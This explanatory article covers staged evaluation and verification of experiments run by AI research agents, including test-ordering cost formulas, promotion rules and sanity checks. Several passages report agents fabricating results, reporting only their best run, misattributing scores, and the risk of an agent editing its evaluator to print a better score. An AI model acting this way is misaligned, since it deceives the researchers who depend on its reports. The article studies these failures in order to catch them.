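# Staged evaluation and verification of results in experiments run by AI agents

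## How an AI agent runs an experiment and reports a result

An AI research agent is software, built around a large language model (LLM), that does some or all of a scientific study by itself. It proposes an idea, writes code to test it, runs the code, reads the score and reports what happened, often hundreds of times in a row. Anyone who wants to use the results needs to find out which of the agent's ideas work, usually by running them through a series of tests that starts with the one that needs the fewest resources (staged evaluation). They also need to check whether the agent's report of those tests is true (verification).

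Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes an agent as an LLM-based system with a goal and the tools to pursue it, which can plan, break the goal into steps and correct errors. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) adds that in a research agent, the system rather than a person must choose the next action within at least one stage of the research. A model that a person prompts separately for every step is therefore not a research agent. Most examples below come from machine learning and computational science because the code, logs and outputs are available to inspect.

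Before LLMs, engineers already used programs to search a predefined space of designs and settings for better models, an approach called AutoML. When Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding employees, published an agent that improves training code, critics objected that he had rediscovered AutoML. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports his reply that an LLM writes arbitrary code and learns from its previous experiments. Ding and colleagues note that AutoML searches usually came with an objective, automatic check of success. An LLM agent writes the experiment itself, and often the report, so mistakes can occur in more places.

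### The running example

Suppose a researcher has a script that trains a small language model and asks an agent to propose 1,000 changes to it, such as a different learning rate or a new kind of attention layer. Most of the changes will have no effect or make the results worse, and the researcher wants to find the few that help. Each change is a candidate, meaning one change, program or method that an agent proposes for testing.

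The set-up follows Karpathy's *autoresearch* (2026), which has three main files. The first prepares the data and contains the scoring code, and the agent may not edit it. The second is the training script, which the agent edits freely. The third holds plain-language instructions from the human. Every run trains for exactly five minutes on a single graphics processor and ends with a score in bits per byte, which is roughly the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of text it did not train on. Lower scores are better. The fixed training time makes candidates comparable on the same machine, but not across machines. At about 12 runs an hour, 1,000 candidates take three and a half days.

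The researcher can expect to keep between 25 and 38 of the 1,000 candidates if the rates from earlier runs hold. Karpathy's two-day run of 700 experiments yielded 20 improvements, according to Kahn. Ning, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*, kept 45 of 1,197 candidates across three tasks, and 5 of 200 in the task closest to this example. The gains may also be very uneven. Safdar and Saadeldin (2026), in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, had one agent redesign an image-recognition model over about ten weeks, using about 2,400 processor-hours. A single early idea produced roughly 80 percent of the accuracy gain on their first benchmark.

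### From idea to report

Safdar and Saadeldin's agent starts each loop by reading the log of all earlier attempts, then proposes a change to one variable. It writes down its reason and either cites a source or states that the idea is its own extrapolation. All this goes in the log before the run begins, so a later reader can compare the stated reason with the outcome. The log is an artifact, meaning any file that a run leaves behind, and it also serves as the agent's memory. Ning and colleagues tested the effect of such a memory and found that agents that could read the shared record made 16 improvements in 200 trials, while agents without it made 3. Each setup was run only once, but the gap is wide.

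Next the agent edits the code, which produces a diff (a line-by-line record of what changed) and a configuration file with the settings. The agent should not be able to edit the evaluator, the code or procedure that turns a candidate's output into a score. Otherwise, the easiest way to get a better score is to add a line of code that prints one. Ning and colleagues kept their evaluator outside the editable files. In their language-model task, a protected program extracted the score from the log, and in a speed task, a separate script did the timing.

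Then the code runs, either directly or, in larger systems such as *Athanor* (2026), through separate services that run the jobs and record the results in a shared record. *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026) prints its instructions for this step. The agent sends all output to a log file and searches it for the line with the score. If there is no such line, the run has crashed, and the agent reads the last 50 lines, fixes the fault if it is something like a typo, and tries again. It kills any run that goes more than ten minutes over its allotted time. These instructions amount to a sanity check, a fast test of whether an experiment works at all. Failures at this stage are common. About 560 of Ning and colleagues' 1,197 trials never produced an eligible score, because the code crashed, ran over time, exceeded a size limit or missed a required accuracy.

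If the run finishes, the evaluator computes the score, which in the running example is the bits per byte after five minutes of training. The researcher ultimately wants to improve the score on the full benchmark, the complete test, which here is a full-length training run of a larger model followed by a battery of language tasks. The five-minute score is a proxy, a measurement that takes less compute and that the researcher uses to predict the full benchmark score. A proxy may predict well or badly. The prediction held at least in Karpathy's case, where the 20 changes his agent found on a small model still sped up training by 11 percent when he applied them to a larger one.

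Luck and overuse of the test data can distort even a correctly computed score. Training involves random choices, such as the starting values of the model's parameters. A number called the seed fixes these choices, so running the same code with a different seed changes the score. The model never trains on the validation text, but after 1,000 comparisons on that text, the changes that were kept may suit it in particular. VentureBeat reports that a user of *autoresearch* worried that so many experiments would "spoil" the validation set. Held-out test data, which neither the agent nor the selection process has used, guards against this.

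A promotion rule then decides which candidates to keep. Safdar and Saadeldin used the simplest one. If the score beats the current best, the agent saves the change and builds on it; otherwise it restores the old code. They attribute most of their agent's preference for small, safe steps to this rule, since it rewards nothing else. The rule also accepts false improvements, because among 1,000 candidates some will beat the best score by luck alone. *AutoScientists* (2026) calls the result "champion pollution" and describes a stricter rule. It estimates how much the score varies between seeds (the standard deviation, σ) and immediately accepts a gain of more than 2σ. A smaller gain needs a second run with a new seed, and the candidate passes only if both runs beat the current best. Agents can also make the opposite error and discard promising work. In two case studies of open-ended research,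 AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* found that agents relied on low-quality or synthetic data to drop directions that expert reviewers thought impressive.

A researcher can test candidates in stages, where a candidate must pass each test to reach the next, which takes more compute. In the running example, the stages might be a sanity check of a few seconds, the five-minute run, an hour-long run with several seeds and finally the full benchmark, so that only a few candidates go through the longest tests. The top candidate then needs a confirmation run, a new test whose conditions were fixed beforehand and whose score played no part in the selection. The framework in *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) takes a similar step by re-running its top few configurations on seeds that were not used to find them.

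Finally, the agent writes its report, which may be a row in a results table, an overnight summary or a complete paper. The report's value depends on provenance, the recorded path from a reported number back to the run that produced it. Ning and colleagues' log records each trial's hypothesis, a summary of the code change, the status, the timing, and either a score or the reason for failure. The record should include failures as well as successes. *What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify* (Waks and Glocker, 2026) gives the example of a study in which 20 of 24 planned runs succeed, and someone who sees only those 20 may find them perfectly consistent. Many published systems don't provide enough material for this kind of checking. Of the 24 runnable systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83 percent came with code, but only 38 percent came with the seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce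 a run.

### A good candidate and a true report

A candidate's quality is a separate question from the accuracy of the report about it, since an agent can report accurately on a bad candidate or inaccurately on a good one.

Suppose candidate 212 is a real improvement that lowers the score from 0.998 to 0.990 bits per byte on every seed, and the gain persists in the full benchmark. But in its summary, the agent copies 0.970 from the row for candidate 221. This error is called misattribution, which means reporting a real number as the result of the wrong experiment, metric or run. Fabrication is worse, because the agent reports a number or a piece of work that it never produced. According to NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers*, the computer scientist Nihar Shah and his colleagues found fabricated results in the output of two well-known research agents, which had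 also run an experiment several times and reported only the best outcome.

Candidate 640 has the opposite problem, in that the agent reports the score accurately but the improvement is meaningless. Its diff changes only the seed. The new run happens to score slightly better, so the simple promotion rule keeps it. A flawed evaluator can also produce a meaningless score that the agent reports accurately. Waks and Glocker point out that a correctly written metric can pass its software tests and still give an invalid result if the code computes it on the wrong portion of the data.

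An agent can report a misleading result without any bug. Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, gave two agents the same American health survey and asked one to find a link between vitamin D and lower depression scores and the other to find none. Both had to make defensible choices about whom to include and what to adjust for. The first agent reported depression scores 0.045 points lower per 10 nmol/L of vitamin D, a small but statistically significant effect, and the second reported essentially zero. Neither had to invent a number. The second agent's margin of error includes the first agent's estimate, so the two analyses contradict each other less than a reader who saw only the headlines would think.

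The two faults therefore need different checks. For candidate 212, tracing the number back to its log exposes the mistake in seconds, and more training runs are unnecessary. For candidate 640, the log matches the report. Re-execution, which means running the submitted code again to see whether the reported result returns, would also support the report, since the same seed should give almost exactly the same result. Other seeds, held-out data or a more demanding evaluation stage are needed to show that the gain isn't real. An LLM judge, a large language model that grades or audits another system's work, might catch either fault if it can inspect the artifacts. With only the write-up, it has much less evidence to use, because Waks and Glocker's analysis identifies the write-up as the part of the study that the agent controls most directly and with the least effort.

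Staged evaluation depends on accurate reporting when the agent itself copies scores into the table that the promotion rule uses. A single false entry can then send a useless candidate to the next stage or drop a good one. The agent can't introduce a false entry this way if the evaluator writes the score directly, as in Ning and colleagues' system.

### Why checking has become the scarce step

At ten minutes per candidate, the researcher would need about 167 hours, or four working weeks, to read the diffs and logs of all 1,000 candidates, while the runs themselves take three and a half days. Google DeepMind, which builds research agents, sees the same imbalance across science. It says agents have made ideas and candidate solutions abundant but do not yet help as much with validating them. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* describes an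 experiment in which 936 agents published 936 studies in 12 weeks.

Fa and Culjak share the worry that agents produce claims faster than science can verify them, but they add that an agent that can generate analyses with little effort can generate attempts to refute them just as easily. This applies most strongly where the whole experiment is code. Some systems already do this. In Fujimura's (2026) *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, a reviewer from another model family reruns each study from its records before the agent revises the paper. In the experiment with 936 agents, executing the code and data caught flaws that AI review of the text alone had missed. Computers can therefore do much of the checking. Human attention is the tighter constraint, and how far computers can relieve it depends on how often the automated checks are themselves wrong.

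## Why cheap tests come first

Human attention may be the tighter constraint, but computing time also runs out if every candidate goes through the full benchmark. Suppose one full benchmark in the running example takes 20 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one hour on one graphics processor). Testing all 1,000 candidates would take 20,000 GPU-hours, or more than two years on a single processor. Testing in stages avoids most of this computation.

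Slow tests also delay an agent that needs each score before it can choose its next idea. Google Cloud's *Quantify the optimization target*, a guide to AlphaEvolve, Google's agent for improving programs, recommends keeping each evaluation to about ten minutes. If the full evaluation takes longer, the guide suggests running a quicker check on every candidate and the full evaluation only on promising ones.

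### The cost of a series of tests

Let c₁ be the cost of the first test and p₁ the share of candidates that pass it, and likewise for later tests, where each share counts only the candidates that reach that test. Every candidate takes the first test. A share p₁ goes on to the second, which therefore adds p₁ × c₂ to the average cost, and a share p₁ × p₂ goes on to the third. The expected cost per candidate is

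c₁ + p₁c₂ + p₁p₂c₃ + …

In the running example, suppose the sanity check takes 0.01 GPU-hours (36 seconds) and 60 percent of candidates pass. The short run consists of two five-minute runs with different seeds, which take about 0.2 GPU-hours in total, including loading time, and the promotion rule passes the best 10 percent. All 1,000 candidates take the sanity check (10 GPU-hours), 600 take the short run (120 GPU-hours) and 60 take the full benchmark (1,200 GPU-hours). The total is 1,330 GPU-hours, about one-fifteenth of what running the full benchmark on every candidate would take. The full benchmark accounts for 90 percent of that total, so making the sanity check faster would save almost no compute.

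The saving therefore depends mostly on how few candidates reach the last stage. Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, searched for programs that decide which parts of a long prompt a language model can drop from memory. In a search of 1,500 steps, about 12 percent of candidates survived all the stages, and they estimate that staging gave about an eightfold saving. A saving that large requires that no more than one candidate in eight reach the last stage. They also give a typical pass rate into that stage of 30 to 40 percent, which would limit the saving to about threefold. The two rates may describe different runs, but a survival rate alone isn't enough to calculate a saving.

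Costs and pass rates can also change during a search. In *Where Should the Evaluation Budget Go in LLM-Driven Agent Scaffold Evolution?* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026), an LLM improved scaffolds, the programs that coordinate an agent's model calls and tools. In one setup, each candidate first ran on 20 percent of the tasks, and only those that met a top-25-percent threshold ran on the full set. The formula predicts 40 to 45 percent of the cost of full testing, depending on whether the second stage repeats the first tasks, but the measured cost was about 55 percent. One possible reason is that candidates improve during the search, so more than a quarter of them meet a threshold based on earlier ones. Better candidates also tended to use more tokens per task, which made those that passed more expensive to test than average.

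### Which test goes first

The best order depends on both the cost of a test and the share of candidates it rejects. To see why, take two neighbouring tests, A and B, somewhere in a longer series. Assume they are independent, meaning that a candidate's result on one test doesn't change its chance of passing another. For each candidate that reaches the pair, the expected costs are

A then B: c_A + p_A × c_B

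B then A: c_B + p_B × c_A

Swapping the two changes nothing else. The earlier tests come before the pair either way, and the share that passes both is p_A × p_B in either order, so the later tests cost the same. A should therefore go first if

c_A + p_A × c_B < c_B + p_B × c_A

Collecting the c_A terms on the left and the c_B terms on the right gives c_A(1 − p_B) < c_B(1 − p_A). Dividing both sides by (1 − p_A)(1 − p_B) then gives

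c_A / (1 − p_A) < c_B / (1 − p_B)

Since 1 − p is the share of candidates that a test rejects, each side is the cost per rejected candidate. Any series that isn't sorted by this ratio contains a neighbouring pair in the wrong order, and swapping that pair lowers the total cost. Repeating these swaps sorts the series, so the sorted order has the lowest total cost.

In the running example, the ratio is 0.01 / 0.4 = 0.025 for the sanity check and 0.2 / 0.9 = 0.22 for the short run. For the full benchmark it is at least 20, because a test can at most reject every candidate. The order in the example is therefore right. Putting the short run before the sanity check would raise the total only from 1,330 to 1,401 GPU-hours, but putting the full benchmark before the short run would raise it to more than 12,000.

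A test that uses little compute but rejects almost nothing need not come first. Suppose the researcher adds a check that takes 0.005 GPU-hours per candidate and rejects 1 percent of candidates. Its ratio of GPU-hours to fraction rejected is 0.5, which is higher than the short run's, so it belongs after the short run even though the short run takes 40 times as long in GPU-hours. Just before the short run, checking 600 candidates would use 3 GPU-hours and save 1.2 by preventing six short runs. After the short run, checking the remaining 60 candidates uses 0.3 GPU-hours and prevents as many full benchmarks as the earlier check would have.

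Sorting the tests still leaves the choice of whether to run an optional one at all. *Optimal Test Point Selection for Sequential Manufacturing Processes* describes the same choice in a factory, where rejecting a faulty item early avoids further work on it but every test adds its own cost. In experiments, a test reduces total compute if it uses less than the share of candidates it rejects multiplied by the expected compute for the remaining stages. The short run meets this condition because it uses 0.2 GPU-hours and saves an average of 0.9 × 20 = 18 GPU-hours.

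The ordering rule is much older than AI agents. *Time-critical testing and search problems* (2021) credits it to Mitten (1960), Boothroyd (1960) and Kadane (1969), who found it independently. One application was final inspection in factories, which Kumar, Sarma and Sekhar describe in *The Least Cost Testing Sequence Problem*. An item must pass every test, and the inspector stops at the first failure, as in staged evaluation.

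Simon and Kadane (1975), in *Optimal Problem-Solving Search*, studied a search through several boxes, where each box has an independent chance of containing an object and the searcher stops at the first find. A find ends the search just as a rejection ends the testing of a candidate, so the best order is again by cost divided by the chance of stopping, lowest first. Kadane and Simon, in *Optimal Detection Search*, extended the result to a wider class of problems, using the same kind of swap as the proof above.

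### Good candidates lost along the way

The 15-fold saving doesn't account for good candidates that fail an early test. Suppose 30 of the 1,000 candidates would improve the full benchmark score. If a good candidate passes the sanity check with probability 0.98 and then the short run with probability 0.7, its chance of reaching the full benchmark is 0.98 × 0.7, or about 69 percent, so on average about 21 of the 30 get through. Staged testing then uses about 65 GPU-hours per good candidate found, while testing everything takes 667, which reduces the saving to about 10-fold.

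The researcher could relax the promotion rule to lose fewer good candidates. The last row below shows the case where the short run passes the best 20 percent instead of the best 10, which raises a good candidate's chance of passing from 0.7 to 0.9.

| Procedure | Total GPU-hours | Good candidates found, out of 30 | GPU-hours per good candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full benchmark for all | 20,000 | 30 | 667 |
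| Short run passes 10 percent | 1,330 | about 21 | 65 |
| Short run passes 20 percent | 2,530 | about 26 | 96 |

The looser rule finds about six more good candidates for an extra 1,200 GPU-hours. If the agent can keep producing ideas of the same quality, the researcher would do better to keep the strict rule and spend those hours testing new candidates, which would find about 19 good ones. The looser rule makes more sense when ideas are running out or when a few matter far more than the rest, as in Safdar and Saadeldin's study.

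Losses multiply as the series gets longer. Viola and Jones (2004), in *Robust Real-Time Face Detection*, calculated this for a classifier cascade, a series of increasingly complex programs that each discard image regions without a face. If each of ten stages keeps 99 percent of the faces, the cascade keeps about 90 percent. At 70 percent per stage, it would keep only 3 percent. Viola and Jones therefore set the threshold of an early, simple classifier so that it kept every face in their validation data and still rejected half of the other regions. In a test of the general approach, ten small classifiers in series were about as accurate as one large classifier and almost ten times faster.

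A researcher testing an agent's ideas can copy this approach by making the early tests lenient. Setting the threshold is harder, though, because the researcher may know of only a few changes that improve the full benchmark, whereas Viola and Jones had thousands of labelled faces.

The results from Luo and colleagues suggest that early rejection lowers scores only slightly on average. With the 20-percent first stage, the selected programs scored 0.695 on unseen test tasks in one search system and 0.701 in another, compared with 0.697 and 0.709 under full testing. Scores on individual benchmarks changed much more. In the second system, one fell from 0.884 to 0.820 and another rose from 0.773 to 0.792. Three runs per setting are too few to establish the size of the loss.

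### Early failures are easier to explain

Quick tests also help the researcher or agent find out what went wrong. A program that crashes in the first 36 seconds leaves an error message that usually points to the faulty line, but a disappointing score after 20 GPU-hours could come from a bug, a wrong setting, an unlucky seed or a bad idea. A narrower test leaves fewer possible explanations for a failure. In *Every Time I Hire a Linguist, Inference Costs Go Down* (2026), for example, the first stage runs a text-compression program on two samples and rejects it if the output is empty, isn't text or has the wrong length.

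Poudel and colleagues record such failures as "invalid output", separately from low quality. They tightened the check for invalid output after two programs that were supposed to discard most of the stored prompt kept all of it. Both scored 95.6, the same as with no compression, because a small piece of code that limited the size of the selection had disappeared. With the code restored, they scored 68.2 and 27.0 on the complete benchmark. Counting the items kept exposes this fault immediately, whereas the benchmark score had made the programs look excellent.

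Many failures at the same early stage can also point to a problem with the set-up rather than with individual candidates. Poudel and colleagues ran 500 rounds from one starting program, and no candidate reached the 45 points needed to pass the first benchmark stage. The best scored 6.2. They concluded, without running the longer test on any candidate, that small edits could not turn that starting program into a good design.

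If a late failure needs investigating, a similar ratio gives the best order for checking possible causes. *A Comparison of Decision Analysis and Expert Rules for Sequential Diagnosis* (2013) shows that when exactly one component is faulty, the way to use the fewest resources is to divide the resources each test needs by the probability that its component is faulty, then test the component with the lowest ratio first. Suppose a bad score on the full benchmark has a 30 percent chance of coming from a wrong setting and a 50 percent chance of coming from a bad idea. The researcher should still check the settings first if that takes a minute and retesting the idea takes 20 GPU-hours.

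### When the rule breaks

The swap argument assumes that tests are independent, but tests of the same candidate often aren't. Suppose tests A and B each take one minute and reject the same half of the candidates, while test C takes two minutes and rejects half of whatever reaches it. Their ratios of time to share rejected, measured separately, are 2, 2 and 4, so the ordering rule allows A, B, C, which takes an expected 2.5 minutes per candidate. But B rejects nothing after A, so A, C, B is faster, at 2.25 minutes. The rule fails because the share of candidates a test rejects can depend on which tests came before it. The expected-cost formula still works because it uses the share that passes among the candidates that reach each test.

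Ünlüyurt (2025) reports in *Sequential testing problem* that finding the best order for dependent tests is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly. One method guarantees an expected cost of at most four times the minimum. But four stages have only 24 possible orders, and the researcher can compare them all if some candidates have taken every test.

Dependence also makes a second, similar test less useful than it looks. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) models a series of checks that each catch 70 percent of wrong answers on average, starting from a set in which half the answers are wrong. If the checks were independent, 0.2 percent of the answers that passed five of them would be wrong. With a moderate correlation between checks, the figure is 4.7 percent, because the wrong answers that pass the early checks are the most likely to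 pass the later ones too. Extra checks can even make the surviving set worse if they remove correct answers faster than wrong ones. This is a theoretical result tested on synthetic data, but the same reasoning applies to candidates. A second short run on the same small model and the same validation text may let through most of the bad candidates that passed the first, each of which then uses 20 GPU-hours.

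Some tests can't move because they need the output of another step. Training a model rejects nothing by itself, so its ratio is infinite and the rule would put it last, but the model can't be scored until it is trained. Treating the two steps as one test, as the short run already does, solves this. *Optimal Strategies for a Class of Constrained Sequential Problems* (Kadane and Simon, 1977) gives an algorithm that finds the best order under any such constraints, although Ünlüyurt notes that the general problem is again NP-complete. Poudel and colleagues also face this kind of constraint. They begin with a syntax and import check that almost every candidate passes, because nothing else can run until the code loads.

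The most serious problem arises when good candidates are rare and the cheap test tends to reject them. For example, a change might slow learning at first and help only in a long training run. The staged series in the running example costs 6.65 percent as much as testing everything, so it loses its advantage for any type of good candidate with less than a 6.65 percent chance of reaching the full benchmark. If a slow starter has a 5 percent chance of passing the short run, finding one costs more through the stages than by testing every candidate in full. The total saving still looks like 15-fold because the cost figures don't account for the good candidates that the short run rejected.

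These losses are hard to measure directly. In the example, the cheap tests reject 940 candidates, of which about 9, or roughly 1 in 100, are good. The researcher would need to run the full benchmark on about 100 rejected candidates to expect to find even one good one. That would take 2,000 GPU-hours, more than the whole staged search. Running ten known improvements through the two cheap tests would take only about 2 GPU-hours and would at least reveal a test that rejects most good changes, as long as the researcher didn't originally find those improvements with the same short run.

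## What each stage checks in working systems

Early stages usually test whether a candidate works at all, and later ones test how good it is. AlphaEvolve offers this as an option called an evaluation cascade (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025, *AlphaEvolve*). The user supplies test cases of increasing difficulty. AlphaEvolve first runs each new program on a small scale to remove faulty ones before a full evaluation, which can take around 100 compute-hours per candidate.

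### Static checks and tiny runs

Google Cloud's guidance for AlphaEvolve users divides testing into validation, verification and evaluation. According to Google Cloud's *Logical architecture of an evaluation harness for AlphaEvolve*, validation checks the code for syntax errors and security violations without running its main logic. Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* adds policy checks, because code that runs correctly may still break a company's rules, for example by importing an unapproved software package. In the running example, validation takes a fraction of a second to reject a training script with a missing bracket or a diff that changes the scoring file. It can easily miss a layer that receives a matrix of the wrong shape, because that error often appears only when the code runs.

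Verification runs the program in an isolated environment and counts how many functional tests it passes. For a training script, the researcher can use a tiny dataset and have the script train for a few steps, save the model, reload it and compute a score. This catches wrong matrix shapes, as well as bugs in the saving code that would otherwise crash the run only after training had finished. It misses faults that depend on scale, such as a model that runs out of memory at full size or a learning rate that makes training unstable after a thousand steps.

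Only candidates that pass both tiers reach evaluation, which measures performance. If validation fails, the evaluator skips the other tiers and returns a large negative score. One of the two guides suggests −10,000 or −100,000, and the other gives −1 trillion as an example. The penalty has to be lower than any score a working program could get. AlphaEvolve always maximises scores, so a user who wants to reduce a cost has to report it as a negative number. If a valid delivery schedule costs $2 million, its score is −2,000,000, and a crashed program with a penalty of −10,000 would rank above it. In the running example, lower scores are better, so a crashed run would look like a perfect model if the evaluator returned zero for it.

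### Sanity checks for machine learning

A script can pass validation and verification without teaching the model anything. Machine-learning researchers have several quick ways to check for this.

The simplest check is to run the unmodified script and see whether it reproduces its known score. Suppose the known score is 0.998 bits per byte and a change of seed usually moves it by about 0.002. If the script now scores 1.020, the data, the software or the processor has probably changed. A five-minute run is especially sensitive to the processor, because sharing it with another job reduces the number of training steps completed in that time. Without this check, the researcher might see every candidate fail and blame the ideas. The check can't reveal a fault that already affected the known score.

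A model should also be able to memorise one small batch of data. The researcher trains it repeatedly on the same eight passages, with any random noise in the training turned off, and the error on those passages should fall close to zero. If it stays high, part of the model may not be updating, or the learning rate may be far too low. This check doesn't detect mislabelled data, because a model can memorise wrong answers as easily as right ones. It also doesn't detect a bug in an attention layer that lets the model see the next byte while predicting it, because that bug makes the error fall even faster.

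Shuffled labels can expose the attention bug. In a task with ten equally common classes, a model trained on randomly reassigned labels should classify only about 10 percent of new examples correctly. A much higher score means that the labels are leaking into the inputs or that the test examples also appear in the training data. A language model has no separate labels, but the researcher can shuffle the bytes of the text instead. The best score possible without seeing the answer then depends only on how often each byte occurs, and for ordinary English it is between four and five bits per byte. A model that scores 1 bit per byte on shuffled text can probably see the byte it is predicting. This check misses misleading patterns in the real data. If most of the sick patients in a set of X-rays come from one hospital whose images carry a visible mark, a model can learn to look for the mark. Shuffling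 the labels hides this problem because it breaks the link between the mark and the illness.

The researcher also needs to know that the score changes when it should. A model that gives each of the 256 possible byte values equal probability should score 8 bits per byte, because log₂ 256 = 8. A model trained for one minute should score worse than the same model trained for five. If the two scores are identical, the evaluator may be loading an old saved model. This check tests large differences, so passing it doesn't show that the score can detect a small improvement.

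Some checks don't need to run on every candidate. The researcher can test the baseline and the evaluator before the search and again whenever the machine or the data changes. The small-batch check takes seconds, so it can be part of each candidate's sanity check. The shuffled-text check needs a separate training run, so the researcher might run it only on candidates that change the attention code and on the few that reach the last stage.

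### From ten tasks to the full benchmark

Once a candidate works, most systems test it on part of the benchmark before spending more on it. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that rewrites its own code, so each rewritten agent is a candidate. The main benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems solved by editing existing programs. Every candidate first attempts 10 tasks, which show whether it can still edit code. If it can, it attempts 50 more. It attempts another 140 if it solves more than 40 percent of those 60 tasks and ranks among the top two candidates so far. At the paper's estimate of $350 for 60 tasks, the first stage costs about $58 per candidate and all 200 tasks cost about $1,170. A whole run with 80 rounds of changes took about two weeks and cost an estimated $22,000.

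The early stages cover a narrow range of software. The first 10 tasks all come from Django, a framework for building websites, and the next 50 come from Django and Sphinx, a documentation tool. A candidate that improved only at scientific software would not score higher until the last 140 tasks, which include problems from the astronomy library Astropy.

A partial benchmark can also exaggerate a gain. Zhang and colleagues used a second benchmark, Polyglot, which contains programming exercises in several languages. On a 50-task subset, the score rose from 14.0 percent for the original agent to 38.0 percent for the best new one. On the full benchmark, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent, a gain about a third smaller.

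*Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) used similar stages for a system in which agents share what they learn. The first check has 10 tasks and discards a candidate only if it can't compile or solves none of them. Even this lenient rule can discard a working agent. The starting agent solved 20 percent of SWE-bench Verified, and an agent with that success rate would fail ten equally hard tasks in a row about 11 percent of the time (0.8¹⁰). Candidates that pass this check then attempt 50 tasks chosen to match the difficulty of the full benchmark, and the top two attempt all 500. The final score was 71.0 percent.

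OpenEvolve, an open-source program similar to AlphaEvolve, also supports stages. Version 0.3.2 turns them on by default, according to *AgenticEvolve* (2026), but that paper's experiments ran without them because the evaluators had only one stage. In *What is Your Agent's GPA?*, Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025) used OpenEvolve to rewrite the instructions for LLM judges that grade traces, the step-by-step records of an agent's work. They wanted each judge to give the same trace the same grade every time. They first tried new instructions on one trace, in two runs. Instructions that met a threshold of 0.01 went on to 15 traces with five runs each, or 75 gradings instead of 2.

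One trace is enough to find instructions that don't produce a usable grade, but not to find a judge that gives every trace the same grade, which would be consistent but useless. The final results suggest that the best instructions for judging an agent's plans didn't have this problem, since their Krippendorff's α rose from 0.628 to 0.814. Krippendorff's α compares the disagreement between repeated gradings with the variation across all the traces, so a judge that barely distinguished between traces would score badly.

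AI Scientist-v2 (2025), a system from the company Sakana AI that writes machine-learning papers, divides a single study into stages. Its experiment manager starts with a simple working version of the experiment, tunes the settings, runs the main experiments, and then removes components one at a time to see which ones matter. An LLM chooses the best version from each stage as the starting point for the next. Google Cloud, by contrast, tells AlphaEvolve users to calculate scores with ordinary code, not an LLM.

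### How a candidate earns the next stage

The promotion rules in these systems combine fixed thresholds and rankings in different ways. The table also includes Poudel and colleagues' program search, which tests candidates on small fractions of a long-prompt benchmark.

| Source | Early tests | Largest test in the series | Rule for reaching the largest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, SWE-bench | 10 tasks, then 50 more | 200 tasks in total | Over 40 percent solved and among the top two so far |
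| Weng and colleagues, SWE-bench | 10 tasks, then 50 | All 500 tasks | Top two |
| Jia and colleagues | 1 trace, 2 runs | 15 traces, 5 runs | Threshold of 0.01 |
| Poudel and colleagues | Syntax and imports, then 2 percent of the benchmark | 10 percent of the benchmark | At least 45 points |

With a fixed threshold, the evaluator can decide on each candidate without waiting for others. But a threshold that suits the start of a search may later let almost everything through. A fixed threshold is also unreliable on a short test. On Polyglot, Zhang et al. and Weng et al. both require a candidate to solve more than 40 percent of 10 tasks, which means at least five. If the tasks are equally hard, an agent that would solve 30 percent of all such tasks passes about 15 percent of the time, and one that would solve 50 percent fails about 38 percent of the time.

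Promoting the top few candidates gives the researcher more control over the resources used, since they can fix the number of places in the next stage in advance. But if every candidate in a batch is poor, the best of them still move on. Zhang and colleagues' combined rule avoids this by also requiring candidates to meet the threshold. A ranking can also include earlier candidates. *Large Language Model-Driven Full-Component Evolution of Adaptive Large Neighborhood Search* (2026) describes a search for better versions of an optimisation algorithm. Each candidate first runs for 500 iterations on small problems. It takes the full test, with 1,000 iterations on all the problems, only if it ranks in the top 20 percent of all candidates tested so far in that search.

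A ranking also depends on how the researcher compares noisy scores. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) gives the example of two scaffolds. One always gets 20 percent accuracy. The other gets 12 percent nine times out of ten and 100 percent the rest of the time, averaging 20.8 percent. Ranking by average puts the second scaffold first, although it loses nine out of ten direct comparisons. The paper recommends comparing scaffolds by the probability that one beats the other. It also recommends testing every scaffold on a small set of tasks and retesting the top 20 percent on a larger one, at an estimated half the cost of using the larger set throughout.

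A third kind of rule compares a candidate with its parent, the version the agent modified to create it. In *Trace Evolution Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn from their own past work, a new version replaces the current one if its success rate on validation tasks is at least as high. Otherwise, the system restores the current version. Because ties pass, the agent can accept changes that have no effect yet but may help later. Harmful changes can also pass by luck, because even an unchanged agent's score varies from round to round in this benchmark.

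Requiring each new version to beat its parent can end a promising line of work too early. In Zhang and colleagues' SWE-bench run, the line that led to the best agent included two versions that scored lower than their parents, at iterations 4 and 56. This rule would have removed both. Their system keeps every agent that compiles and can still edit code, and chooses future parents at random, with better odds for agents with high scores and few working descendants. Poudel and colleagues compromise by requiring a candidate to beat only the best previous candidate of a similar kind, so an unusual program can survive even if its score is well below the overall best.

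A system can use one of these rules to decide which candidates receive larger tests and another to decide which ones the agent may build on. A researcher can then be strict about the first decision and lenient about the second. In Zhang and colleagues' system, for example, a candidate that never reaches the 200-task test can still become a parent.

### What the agent learns from a failure

An agent that receives only "rejected" has little to guide its next proposal. AlphaEvolve's prompts therefore usually include earlier programs, their scores, and the results of running them. Google Cloud's architecture guide recommends returning an overall score, the scores and penalties behind it, and a text description of what went wrong. In the running example, an agent told that the model ran out of memory might try the same idea with a smaller batch, while an agent given only a score of −10,000 might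 abandon the idea.

The two Google Cloud guides differ on whether the agent sees error logs. The architecture guide says that error logs go into later prompts so the LLM can learn from them. The implementation guide says that AlphaEvolve ignores programs that fail validation and doesn't use their logs to direct the search, although people can study them afterwards. A user who relies on the logs to prevent repeated mistakes should first check that they appear in the prompts.

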